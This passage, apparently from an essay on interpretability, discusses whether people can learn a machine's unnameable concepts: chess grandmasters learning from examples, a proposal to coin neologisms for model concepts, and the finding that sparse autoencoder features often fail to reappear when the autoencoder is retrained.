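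The grandmasters didn't need a name for any of this. They learned from examples, as Zettersten and Lupyan's participants did with hard-to-name colours and shapes. An "unnameable" split may therefore be one that people haven't yet practised seeing.

But four people are a very small sample, and top grandmasters are unusually well prepared to find a pattern in a chess position. Their success is only weak evidence that an online worker could learn a direction in CLIP's image space. Better play also doesn't prove that a player has learned the machine's concept, since a different idea could lead to the same moves. Teaching is also slow, and a sparse autoencoder can have thousands of features, so a builder would need some way to choose the few worth teaching.

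Knowledge of a feature is also hard to pass on without a word for it. A person who has learned to see the feature could label new images with it, but couldn't use it to describe an unseen animal to someone who hasn't had the same training.

### Coining new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, so no existing word will fit some machine concepts exactly. They propose creating neologisms to teach people a machine's concepts and to teach machines exactly what people mean. They say a good neologism should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to carry precise information.

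The idea fits Lupyan and Zettersten's argument about words and categories. It would also change what counts as a failure in experiments like those of 2011, because a split that nobody can name would be a candidate for a new word if people could learn to recognise it.

But the demonstrations cover only one of the two directions. Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. People already understand length and variety, so the new words gave them more control over the model without teaching them anything new. Researchers still need to test whether people can learn a word for something only the machine distinguishes, which is the direction that matters for unnameable splits.

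Another difficulty is that the concept may disappear when someone trains the autoencoder again. Li trained several autoencoders on the same images from different random starts and paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another run. Li then removed each feature in a pair from the network separately and compared the effects on the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed, while no randomly matched pair did. So in the first setting, most words coined for features from one run would have had nothing to refer to in the next.
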